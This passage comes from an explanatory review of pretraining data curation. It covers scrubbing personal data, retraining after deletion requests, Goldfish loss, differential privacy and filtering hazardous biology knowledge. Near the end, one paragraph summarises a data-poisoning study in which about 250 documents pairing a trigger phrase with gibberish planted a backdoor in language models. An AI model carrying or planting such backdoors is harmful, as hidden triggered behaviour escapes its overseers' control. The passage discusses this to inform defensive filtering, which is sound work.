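Scrubbing can make a model worse at tasks that require personal details. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on their conversations, once with the personal details left in and once with them scrubbed. In some conversations, a user asked for an email to a doctor or asked which hospitals on a list supplied with the question were nearby.

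Scrubbing did little harm on general measures. Perplexity on held-out medical replies rose only from 2.37 to 2.47. But the model trained on scrubbed text learned to write labels such as PERSON where a name belonged. When requests involved personal details, only 64.3% of its medical replies and 84.8% of its legal replies were free of such labels. The model trained on the original text never wrote them.

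These percentages may overstate how useful the replies were, because the measure checks only for leftover labels, and a reply with the wrong name would pass. A curator could avoid the labels by replacing real details with invented ones of the same type, but Furukawa and Oprea did not test this.

### How much an attacker needs to know

If scrubbing misses a detail, the risk depends partly on what an attacker already knows. Wei and colleagues tested this with biographies they had put in Hubble's training data. Some described invented people, with nine details each, including a birthplace, a university and an email address. Others came from real cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The researchers tried to recover one detail at a time, giving the model different amounts of the rest of the biography.

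After training on 16 copies, the 8B model supplied a missing detail nearly 100% of the time when the prompt contained most of the other details, but much less often when it contained only a name. A stranger who knows only a person's name will therefore often fail to extract the other details, unless the training data describes that person in varied wording, as it probably does for anyone who appears on several websites.

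The models also memorized some types of detail, including occupations and email addresses, differently from others. A model that does not reveal a person's employer may still reveal their email address from the same page.

Text can reveal private information without stating it. Wei and colleagues inserted chats into the training data in which users implied their interests and circumstances. Given a description of a user and ten usernames, the 8B model picked the right username 34% of the time for chats that appeared 64 times in the training data, compared with 10% by chance. When given a username and asked to pick the description, it did little better than chance. A scrubber that removes addresses and phone numbers would leave these chats intact, although masking the usernames would break the link to the person.

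### How deleting one person's details can expose another's

Deleting personal data and retraining can also cause a model to reveal details it did not reveal before. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text with email addresses inserted, each only once. They gave the model 25,000 short prompts taken from web pages and recorded every training address in its output. Then they deleted the addresses it had revealed from the data, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the test.

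The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first model had not. Borkar and colleagues had to delete and retrain four times before the same prompts stopped producing new addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Retraining always involves some randomness, so for comparison they trained five more models on the unchanged data. The models trained after a deletion consistently produced more new addresses than these five.

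The newly exposed addresses had been close to extractable from the start. They were already more predictable to the first model than addresses that no model ever produced, and a small change in the training data was enough to make them extractable.

Adding addresses to the training data also exposed people. When Borkar and colleagues sampled outputs at random, a model trained on half of the addresses produced 57 of them, while a model trained on all of them produced 283. Part of the increase came from addresses that both models had seen. Extraction of one group of addresses, which was in every dataset, increased about 7.5 times when all the others were added. Deleting addresses therefore probably reduces the total number that leak, but it can change whose address leaks.

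An address can also become extractable well after the model has trained on it, usually because later text contains similar names. Borkar and colleagues found 177 such cases. When they removed the text with overlapping names from the later training data, only 10 of the addresses still became extractable. This is another reason not to rely on placing sensitive data early in training.

These experiments used fine-tuning, where personal data can make up a large share of the text, and tested only email addresses, which often share first names and domains. The effects may be weaker in pretraining or for other kinds of detail. Still, a developer who retrains a model after deletion requests should test whether it outputs other people's details, as well as those of the people who asked.

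### Copyrighted books

As Wei and colleagues note, copyright generally protects a work's expression, not its facts, so verbatim memorization matters more here than fact recall. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, memorize much more of some books than others. Llama 3.1 70B memorized *1984* almost completely, which is unusual. Researchers have also recovered near-complete books from a production model.

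This unevenness probably arises mainly because some books' text appears more often in the training data, since popularity made little difference in Hubble when the number of copies was equal. Outside such experiments, passages from popular books have many more copies because people post excerpts and quotations across the web. If a curator deletes a book but leaves those excerpts, the model may still be able to recite the book's best-known passages.

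Only a few books need much protection against recitation. Curators can start with the most widely quoted books, search the whole dataset for text that closely matches them, and test the finished model on each one separately.

Curators may also want to leave out works whose owners object to their use, even if a model would never reproduce them. The developers of the Apertus models excluded every website whose owner had opted out of popular AI crawlers by January 2025, and they removed older copies of those sites too (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*). But an opt-out covers only the owner's own site, so if a newspaper opts out and a blog that quotes its articles does not, the quotations stay in the data.

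### Goldfish loss

Because curators can't find every copy, some developers also change what a model learns from the text that remains. Goldfish loss, which *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) introduced, leaves some tokens out of the loss:

loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ G_i × log P(x_i | all earlier tokens)

Here x_i is the i-th token, G_i is 1 if the loss includes that token and 0 if it skips it, and |G| is the number of included tokens. The model still uses a skipped token as context for later ones, but it isn't trained to predict that token. When the model generates the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess can lead it away from the original text.

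The gaps must be in the same places in every copy. If training skipped a different random 2% of tokens each time, a second copy would fill nearly all the gaps left by the first. A hash function prevents this by turning the preceding tokens into a number that determines whether to skip the next one, so identical copies have the same gaps.

Apertus skipped 2% of tokens in training, choosing them based on the preceding 50 tokens. To test the method, Hernández-Cano and colleagues inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly public-domain books, into the training data between 1 and 128 times. They then compared the models' 500-token continuations with the originals on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.188 on passages it had seen 128 times and 0.178 on passages it had never seen. Prompts of up to 5,000 tokens did not meaningfully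 raise the scores.

The models sometimes fell into repetitive loops under greedy decoding, which could have hidden memorization. Hernández-Cano and colleagues therefore also drew tokens at random, which produced more normal text. The scores were again almost the same for passages seen 128 times (0.180) and unseen ones (0.175).

This result alone doesn't show that Goldfish loss prevented recitation, because no version of Apertus was trained with the ordinary loss for comparison. Dilution alone may have prevented it. In Apertus's 15 trillion training tokens, 128 copies make up the same share as about 4 copies among 500 billion, and at that level Hubble's 8B model had memorized very little. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* provides stronger evidence because it compares the two losses directly. Smaller models trained with Goldfish loss recited far less than those trained with the ordinary loss,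 while remaining competitive on standard benchmarks.

Goldfish loss works poorly when copies differ slightly. Apertus closely reproduced 22 of the 10,672 passages that Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested. All 22 came from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web contains many versions of these texts with different line breaks, and a single extra token changes the hash. Goldfish loss then skips different tokens in different versions, so the model can learn the whole passage by training on several of them. Famous copyrighted novels probably have the same problem, so Goldfish loss may be least effective for the books that ordinary models memorize best.

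Goldfish loss also offers little protection for short secrets, so it can't replace scrubbing. If the loss skips 2% of tokens, a 500-token passage has 10 skipped tokens on average. A 50-token passage has a 36% chance of having none (0.98⁵⁰), and a 10-token phone number has an 82% chance.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects every piece of training text, including secrets that nobody thought to look for. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit of data, and any set S of possible trained models,

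Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy. When both are small, adding or removing one unit can hardly change the probability of any outcome, so the trained model can reveal very little about that unit.

At each training update, the usual method calculates the gradient for each example separately and shrinks any gradient above a fixed size, so that no example can have an unusually large effect. It then adds random noise to the combined gradient. If thousands of examples push the model in the same direction, their effect is much larger than the noise, but the noise mostly hides the effect of a detail that appears in only one example.

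*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters pretrained entirely in this way. The unit of data was a sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, training on one more sequence could raise the probability of any outcome to at most about 7.4 times its original value, plus δ. Suppose a model trained without Varnham's phone number has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing it when someone asks. Training on one sequence that contains the number could raise that chance to at most about 7.5 in a billion.

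The developers prompted VaultGemma with 50-token openings from about a million training passages. None of its continuations reproduced the original text, either exactly or with edits amounting to 10% or less of its length. Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison had memorized a detectable amount of its training data.

The cost was a large drop in performance. The table shows scores on three tests, as percentages:

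| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

VaultGemma's developers estimate that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Private training accounts for only part of the performance gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, which also had a newer design and training method. The gap is largest on trivia, as one would expect if the noise added during training hides facts that appear in only a few sequences.

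### Private models make up more facts

Private models learn fewer facts and also produce more false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, gave models the titles of Wikipedia articles and had them write the articles. An automatic checker compared each claim with the real article. On science topics, it found support for 50.4% of the claims made by Gemma 3 but only 39.5% of those made by VaultGemma, the private model. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it was released before any of these articles existed.

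Ramesh and colleagues also compared the same model fine-tuned with and without differential privacy, a comparison that removes other differences between models. On articles about AI, support fell from 37.7% without privacy to 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. Human raters who checked a sample of the claims also found fewer supported claims with privacy.

One likely cause is that the noise spreads probability over more possible next tokens, including wrong ones. The privately trained models often had lower perplexity on a topic than the ordinary model, but they were less accurate on average. A developer who checks only perplexity could therefore miss the increase in false statements.

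More exposures can help a private model learn a fact, but it may need many. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 epochs. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. With ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per epoch. With ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even after 900 exposures in total. These numbers don't carry over directly to large models. VaultGemma learned some facts with ε = 2, probably because it trained on far more data and averaged each update over about 500,000 sequences, which reduces the effect of the noise.

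### Secrets that appear in many sequences

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence, so it weakens when a secret appears in several. Suppose that Varnham's phone number is in two sequences. Removing the first can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e², and removing the second can change it by the same factor again. Together they can change it by up to e⁴, or about 55. With k sequences, the factor is e^(2k), and δ grows as well:

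δ for k sequences = δ × (1 + e² + e⁴ + … + e^(2(k−1)))

| Sequences with the secret | Largest possible factor | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 in 9 billion |
| 2 | 55 | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| 4 | 3,000 | 1 in 19 million |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 1 in 48,000 |
| 13 | 196 billion | More than 1 |

By this calculation, the guarantee gives no protection to a secret that appears in 13 sequences, because a δ above 1 allows any outcome. Even a secret from a single web page may appear in several sequences, because VaultGemma's developers included some documents up to seven times in the training data, and the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate unit.

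These are worst-case limits, and the actual risk may be much lower. But VaultGemma's memorization test is weak evidence that the risk is low for heavily repeated text. The developers sampled evenly across the data sources, so the test probably included few passages with many copies.

Deduplication makes the guarantee more useful by reducing the number of sequences that contain the same secret, but it can't help much when different pages give the same detail in different words. To protect everything about Varnham, a developer would have to treat all the sequences that mention her as one unit. Finding them would require reliable tools for recognizing people in text, and the lack of such tools already limits scrubbing.

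## Can filtering keep a model ignorant of a hazardous subject?

Filtering can prevent a model from learning much of what it otherwise would about a hazardous subject. In a 2025 experiment, models trained without most documents on a sensitive area of biology scored no better than chance on one version of a test on that subject, but above chance on another. Filtering is less reliable when thousands of documents state the same fact, when a model can infer a fact from other text, or when the aim is to prevent a type of behavior.

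Developers have mainly considered filtering out knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Filtering is meant to stop a model from acquiring such knowledge, whereas many other safeguards, such as training the model to refuse requests, leave the knowledge in the model.

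### Removing a subject instead of a passage

A curator can find a passage by searching for its wording, but a subject has no fixed wording to search for. Suppose a curator wants a model to know nothing about beekeeping. A biography may contain the word "beekeeping" but teach nothing about it, so deleting the biography wouldn't help. A farmer's diary that never uses the word may explain how to get a hive through the winter. The curator therefore has to judge what each document teaches. The curator also has to decide where the subject ends, because pollination and insect diseases are useful to a beekeeper but are also part of the biology that the model should still learn.

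Paraphrases also matter more here, because every document that explains how to feed bees in winter exposes the model to that information again. To check whether filtering worked, researchers ask questions about the subject and compare the answers of a model trained on the filtered data with those of one trained on unfiltered data.

### The two filters in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models ignorant of the topics in WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions cover biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself, so scores can stand in for knowledge that would be dangerous to publish. The test comes with 24,453 research papers on its topics and 66,360 on general biology, which gave the researchers labeled examples of what to remove and what to keep. Their filter had two stages:

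1. **Keywords.** A language model read 15,231 of the papers on the test's topics and listed technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After two rounds of checks, 6,178 terms remained. A program searched every training document for them and sent any document with at least two of the terms to the next stage. The others, almost 92% of the web documents, went straight into the training data.
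2. **Classifier.** A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, estimated the probability that each flagged document was about the target topics. The researchers deleted a document if the estimate for any part of it was above about 1%. With such a low threshold, they deleted many documents that the classifier considered probably harmless.

The original examples were all scientific papers, but web pages on the same topics include news articles, lecture transcripts and exam questions. The researchers therefore used one language model to rewrite papers in those forms and another to label about 75,000 real web documents.

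A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more keywords. It removed about 34.5 million of the 410 million web documents (8.42%), most of them probably on other subjects. The two-stage filter, with the classifier's threshold set at 50%, removed 0.94% of the documents, about a ninth as many.

Building the two-stage filter and running it on all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. About half of this went into generating examples for the classifier. Training a model ten times larger on the same text would take ten times the computation, but the filter would take the same amount as before, so its share would fall to less than 0.1% of the total.

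### Scores before anyone tampers with the models

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from deduplicated web pages, and the last 50 billion were half web pages and half a mix of academic text and instructions. The researchers included more scientific text than usual in this last stage so that the unfiltered model would learn the subject well. For the filtered models, they repeated some of the remaining documents to keep the number of tokens the same.

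The table shows scores on two versions of the test. The first gives the model the question and four options. The second gives it only the question, and the researchers check which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability, after correcting for answer length. Random guessing would score 25% on both.

| Filter on the first 500 billion tokens | Filter on the last 50 billion tokens | Score with options shown | Score without options |
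|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% |

All four filtered models scored about at chance without the answer options and 9 to 12 points above chance with them. The differences between the four filters are small for tests of roughly 900 to 1,100 questions and may be mostly noise. Adding the classifier to the last stage cut the share of documents removed there from 9.36% to 4.96%, without clearly making the models less ignorant of the hazardous subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did little or no harm to the models' general knowledge.

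A filtered model's remaining score when it sees the answer options may not reflect much knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, and three large models that saw only the options, without the questions, scored between 50% and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 of 1,273 questions that all three had guessed correctly, and the table uses the other 868. But those questions still contain clues, since the three models got 27% to 34% of them right from the options alone (calculated by subtracting the 405 questions from each model's total). A filtered model that scores 34% or 35% may therefore be guessing in much the same way, or using general biology to rule out implausible answers.

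A filtered model could also score badly because the filter had removed many multiple-choice questions, so the model was less familiar with the format. To check this, the researchers trained an unfiltered and a filtered model further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions that had passed the keyword filter. Both improved by about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false information about the topics, expecting this to suppress knowledge further, but these documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false text made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better, which is another reason not to treat small differences in score as differences in knowledge.

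A more basic limit is that the test measures whether a model knows facts related to a hazardous subject, not whether it could help someone carry out a dangerous project. The models were also much less capable than the leading models of their time.

### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They scored every document in a pretraining dataset for harmful CBRN information, removed those above a threshold, and trained models from scratch with and without the removed documents. They replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool to keep the two datasets the same size.

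In Chen and colleagues' experiment, filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where chance is again 25%. This cut the model's margin above chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The same calculation for *Deep Ignorance*, using the scores with answer options shown, gives reductions of 35% to 50%. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities, including chemistry and biology.

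The two results are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of weapons and do not report removing guessable questions, so some of the remaining 5.8 points may come from guessing. Their filter also targeted harmful information, while the keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed almost any document that used the vocabulary of the subject. A narrower filter leaves more text that a model can use to learn about related topics.

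Chen and colleagues' comparison of classifiers also shows how hard it is to judge a filter before training on its output. They tested six methods on documents written by language models. The best method, a large model with written instructions on what to flag, achieved an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful documents found with the share of flagged documents that were harmful. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labeled examples, scored 0.94. Running the large model on the whole dataset would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small one to scan everything and tried adding the large one as a second step. Models trained on data from this two-step filter did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained with no filter, and the small classifier worked better alone than with the second step. The researchers suggest that real web documents differed from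 the artificial ones used for testing.

### What developers disclose

Companies that train the largest models say little about their filters. O'Brien and colleagues list several that had mentioned filtering harmful content, and note that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, a co-author, told Fortune (2025) that companies keep such details secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

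OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025, to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using CBRN filters from GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper on the same models, adds that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets. Halving a dataset reduces a model's exposure to a fact much less than a good filter does, because a fact stated in 1,000 of its documents would still appear in about 500.

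OpenAI describes its data processing in more general terms in its GPT-5 document, also from 2025. It mentions filters that reduce personal information and classifiers that help keep out harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors.

Some developers have started by filtering for other purposes. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company removed duplicates, sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and sensitive personal data. The report describes no filter for hazardous subjects and lists detection of individual harms among the plans for future training.

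None of these documents compares the released model with a version trained on unfiltered data. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a model's ignorance, if it has any, comes from filtering.

### What missed documents leave behind

Even an accurate filter misses many documents in a large dataset. Suppose 500,000 documents contain hazardous information and a filter catches 99% of them, leaving 5,000. What a model can learn from these depends on how many documents stated each fact to begin with. If the filter misses documents at random, a fact stated in n documents will appear in about 0.01 × n of them afterward, and the chance that it disappears completely is 0.99ⁿ:

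| Documents stating the fact | Average number left, 99% caught | Chance that none is left | Average number left, 98% caught | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 61% | 1 | 36% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.7% | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| 5,000 | 50 | Practically zero | 100 | Practically zero |

A filter can remove every statement of a specialized fact while leaving dozens of statements of a well-known one. A few remaining statements may not matter much, since models usually need many exposures to learn a fact. Fifty are more likely to matter, particularly with a larger model, and their wording would probably vary.

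The 98% columns roughly match the result from O'Brien and colleagues, whose keyword stage caught about 98% of the relevant documents in a labeled test set. The rate on the open web could be lower, because the test documents came from the same kinds of sources as the examples used to build the filter.

Real filters miss some kinds of documents more than others. A beekeeping filter that works only in English will miss every guide in Portuguese. It could still catch 99% of beekeeping documents overall, but any fact found mainly in Portuguese guides would survive in full. O'Brien and colleagues trained on an English web collection, so their results do not show how well a filter would work across languages.

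A filter also misses more documents in a larger dataset. With 30 times as much web text, the same filter would leave 150,000 hazardous documents instead of 5,000. Their share of the data would stay the same, so dilution might offset some of the increase. But developers usually train larger models on larger datasets, and larger models learn more from rare material.

### When little or indirect text is enough

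GPT-2 is an early example of a model learning from text that a filter missed. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, removed non-English pages from the 40 gigabytes of web text they used to train the model, but later found that about 10 megabytes of French remained, or 0.025% of the data. GPT-2 could still translate from French to English, though badly. It scored 11.5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, while the best system trained without example translations scored 33.5.

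Ten megabytes of French is still around 1.7 million words. A word that occurs once in every 10,000 would appear about 170 times. The model therefore saw common vocabulary and grammar many times, even though the filter removed nearly all the French. The basic terms and principles of a hazardous subject also recur, so a model might learn them from documents the filter missed without learning the specialized details.

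A model may also infer something that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. A model could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and answer other questions about it. A filter that checks documents one at a time would pass all of these examples, because the city can be identified only by combining them.

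The inference was easier in the experiment than it would be in most pretraining data because all the hints were about one city, used the same code number and appeared together in a fine-tuning set. The researchers also found the ability unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complex patterns. A model can't infer details that other facts don't determine, such as Varnham's birthplace.

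Much scientific knowledge is less arbitrary than that. Researchers worked it out from earlier results, and a capable enough model might do the same. Anthropic warns that some capabilities with both harmful and beneficial uses may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. O'Brien, a co-lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, has written that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will fail as models become more capable. The experiments so far can't settle this, because the models they used were probably too weak to infer much.

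Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) give a different warning in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

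In the Hubble experiment, by contrast, adding other text made inserted passages harder for the model to recite. The results may differ because the trigger phrase in the 250 documents appeared nowhere else, so training on ordinary text did little to make the model unlearn what followed it. Those documents also all taught the same simple association, while 5,000 missed documents on a scientific subject would be divided among thousands of facts. With a filter that catches 99%, a single fact would have to appear in 25,000 documents for 250 to get through. The 250-document result is therefore more worrying for a filter meant to keep out one simple behavior than for one aimed at a large body of knowledge.

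### Knowledge and behavior

O'Brien and colleagues propose a related distinction, between propensities and precise knowledge, to explain why filtering worked for biology but has had mixed results for toxic text. They cite two studies in which removing toxic and other harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into harmful answers, even after safety training. The explanation proposed in those studies is that a model may need to have seen harmful behavior to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to propensities, such as being insulting or going along with a harmful request, which require no precise information. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of the training documents, so a model that never sees those documents has little else to learn them from.

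A study of image generators supports the first half of this idea. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same model on datasets that differed in how many of the images were unsafe, a category that included violence, sexual content and hate. They then gave each model 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 designed to draw out unsafe images, and had a classifier judge the results:

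| Unsafe images in training | Unsafe images generated |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Removing every image that the classifier flagged lowered unsafe output by only 4 points compared with training on the original data, in which 1.2% of images were unsafe. All the models produced about 1% unsafe images on the harmless prompts, so the remaining unsafe output came almost entirely from prompts intended to elicit it.

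Imperfect filtering explains little of the remaining 16.6%. When Friedrich and colleagues applied a stricter filter, discarding every image that any of four classifiers flagged (14.7% of the total), 13.6% of the images the model generated were still unsafe. They attribute much of this to the model's ability to combine elements it has learned separately. A model trained on images of people, raised fists and red paint may be able to draw a bloody fight even if no training image showed one.

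The filtering did not cover the generator's text encoder, a separate network that other developers had already trained to turn prompts into numbers. With an encoder designed for safety, the rate fell to 9.6%. A curator who filters one component's training data can therefore still bring in unwanted concepts through another component.

The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When the same 96,000 unsafe images were among 7.9 million in total, the model produced 20.6% unsafe output, compared with 26.2% when they were among 1 million. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for trigger phrases. Each image model trained for the same number of steps, so the one with the smaller dataset trained on each unsafe image about eight times as often. But extra exposures alone don't explain the difference. In a separate run with the unsafe share fixed at 0.6%, doubling the length of training,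 and therefore the exposures, only raised the rate from 18.4% to 18.8%. The results for images and trigger phrases may differ because ordinary images compete with unsafe ones to determine how a model responds to a prompt, while little in ordinary text competes with a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else.

These comparisons involve different kinds of models, and no one has filtered a body of facts and a behavior from the same dataset to see which is easier to prevent. The biology models also had to state particular facts, while an image model could fail by producing anything in a broad unsafe category, which is much easier. For hazardous knowledge, a curator can also choose, to some extent, how broadly to filter. *Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents, while *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) examines removing individual tokens.

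## How much useful knowledge is lost with the filtered data?

In experiments so far, filtering out a hazardous subject has reduced models' general ability only slightly, but it can cause larger losses in neighboring fields. Filters tend to delete harmless documents that resemble hazardous ones, and models need many of those documents to learn the neighboring fields. Removing individual words instead of whole documents reduces the loss.

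### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that a filter removes. Precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. A curator can raise recall by removing documents on weaker evidence, but this lowers precision.

When hazardous documents are rare, precision can be low even if the filter seldom makes a mistake. Suppose a dataset has 500 million documents, of which 500,000 are hazardous. A filter catches 99% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

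- hazardous documents removed: 0.99 × 500,000 = 495,000
- harmless documents removed: 0.01 × 499.5 million ≈ 5 million
- precision: 495,000 / 5.49 million ≈ 9%

The filter removes about ten harmless documents for every hazardous one. To lower that ratio to one to one, it could flag only about one in every 1,000 harmless documents.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report how precision and recall changed with the threshold of a classifier for medical web pages. The 72% in the table is calculated from their other figures:

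| Aim of the threshold | Medical documents caught | Share of removed documents that were medical |
|---|---|---|
| Delete few harmless documents | 51% | 94% |
| Balance the two kinds of error | 85% | About 72% |
| Miss few medical documents | 99% | 45% |

They filtered their training data with the last setting, so more than half of the documents they removed were probably not medical. Medicine is a common subject in the educational web pages they used, and the same error rates would give lower precision for a rarer subject.

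Losing 5 million documents out of 500 million matters little in itself, because a developer can add other text or repeat some of what remains. The subjects of the lost documents matter more. If 4 million of these false positives are among the dataset's 10 million biology documents, the filter removes 40% of the biology. A model might then see many less common biological facts too few times to learn them.

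The keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance* probably made many such mistakes. It removed about nine times as many web documents as the version with a classifier set at 50%. If the smaller number is close to the number of documents on the target topics, about eight in nine of the keyword filter's deletions were false positives. O'Brien and colleagues' random sample of the keywords includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies". The filter deleted any document containing two keywords, so it could have removed an ordinary article about vaccinating transplant patients.

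### Losses that averages can hide

Despite these deletions, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did about as well on general tests as the unfiltered one. The table shows their scores as percentages. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and the other tests cover broad knowledge (MMLU) and common sense.

| Test | No filter | Keyword filter throughout | Keyword filter, with a classifier added in the last stage |
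|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| HellaSwag | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| LAMBADA | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The higher average in the last column comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, which seems unstable. The paper gives the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score as 47.1% in one place and 51.9% in another. Without LAMBADA, the three averages are 59.0, 58.3 and 59.2.

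These averages would barely change if a model lost some of its biology knowledge. High school and college biology make up only about 3% of MMLU's questions, so a 10-point drop in biology would lower the overall score by about 0.3 points. O'Brien and colleagues therefore scored biology separately, but they left virology and medical genetics out of both the biology and the non-biology scores because those subjects overlap with the hazardous topics. A filtered model is also most likely to have lost harmless knowledge in those subjects. O'Brien and colleagues' conclusion that filtering caused no apparent net loss applies to abilities outside biology.

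Other experiments show that an average score can understate the damage to one subject. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the Pile, leaving out one kind of source at a time, and tested them on 27 sets of questions. Leaving out PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8 points and the average by 1.2. Gains in other categories, such as 3.9 points on questions about books, offset part of the drop. Leaving out an entire source is cruder than filtering by subject, but Glarou and Jaggi found a similar pattern with their medical filter, which raised their largest model's loss on the answers to biology questions by 0.44 and on general questions by 0.03.

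### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or delete an entire page, even if only one paragraph is about the forget domain. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford remove individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for a hazardous subject, because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. The forget domain included symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology. Biology was the closest part of the retain domain. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, using two versions of the method:

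- **Masking** leaves medical tokens in the text but skips them when calculating the loss. The model still reads them as context. Goldfish loss works in the same way but chooses tokens without regard to subject.
- **Replacement** skips the same tokens in the loss and also puts a placeholder where each one was, so the model never sees them.

A travel article might contain the sentence "A doctor in the village treated two climbers for malaria with quinine, and they reached the summit in May." A filter might mark "treated", "malaria" and "quinine" as medical. With masking, the model can still learn something about malaria because the word helps it predict the words that follow. Replacement prevents this but leaves gaps in the sentence.

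Labeling tokens is harder than labeling documents, since few collections mark which words belong to a subject. Rathi and Radford produced labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable kind of text:

1. They had a language model describe each feature of an existing autoencoder and had another model pick out the medical ones. After they discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained.
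2. They labeled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly (at least four standard deviations above the mean).
3. They extended the label to any neighboring token that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this step until nothing changed. The label could then cover all of "insert the catheter", where the second step might have caught only "catheter".
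4. They trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labeled tokens and ran it on the whole dataset. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" could refer to a disease or a computer program.

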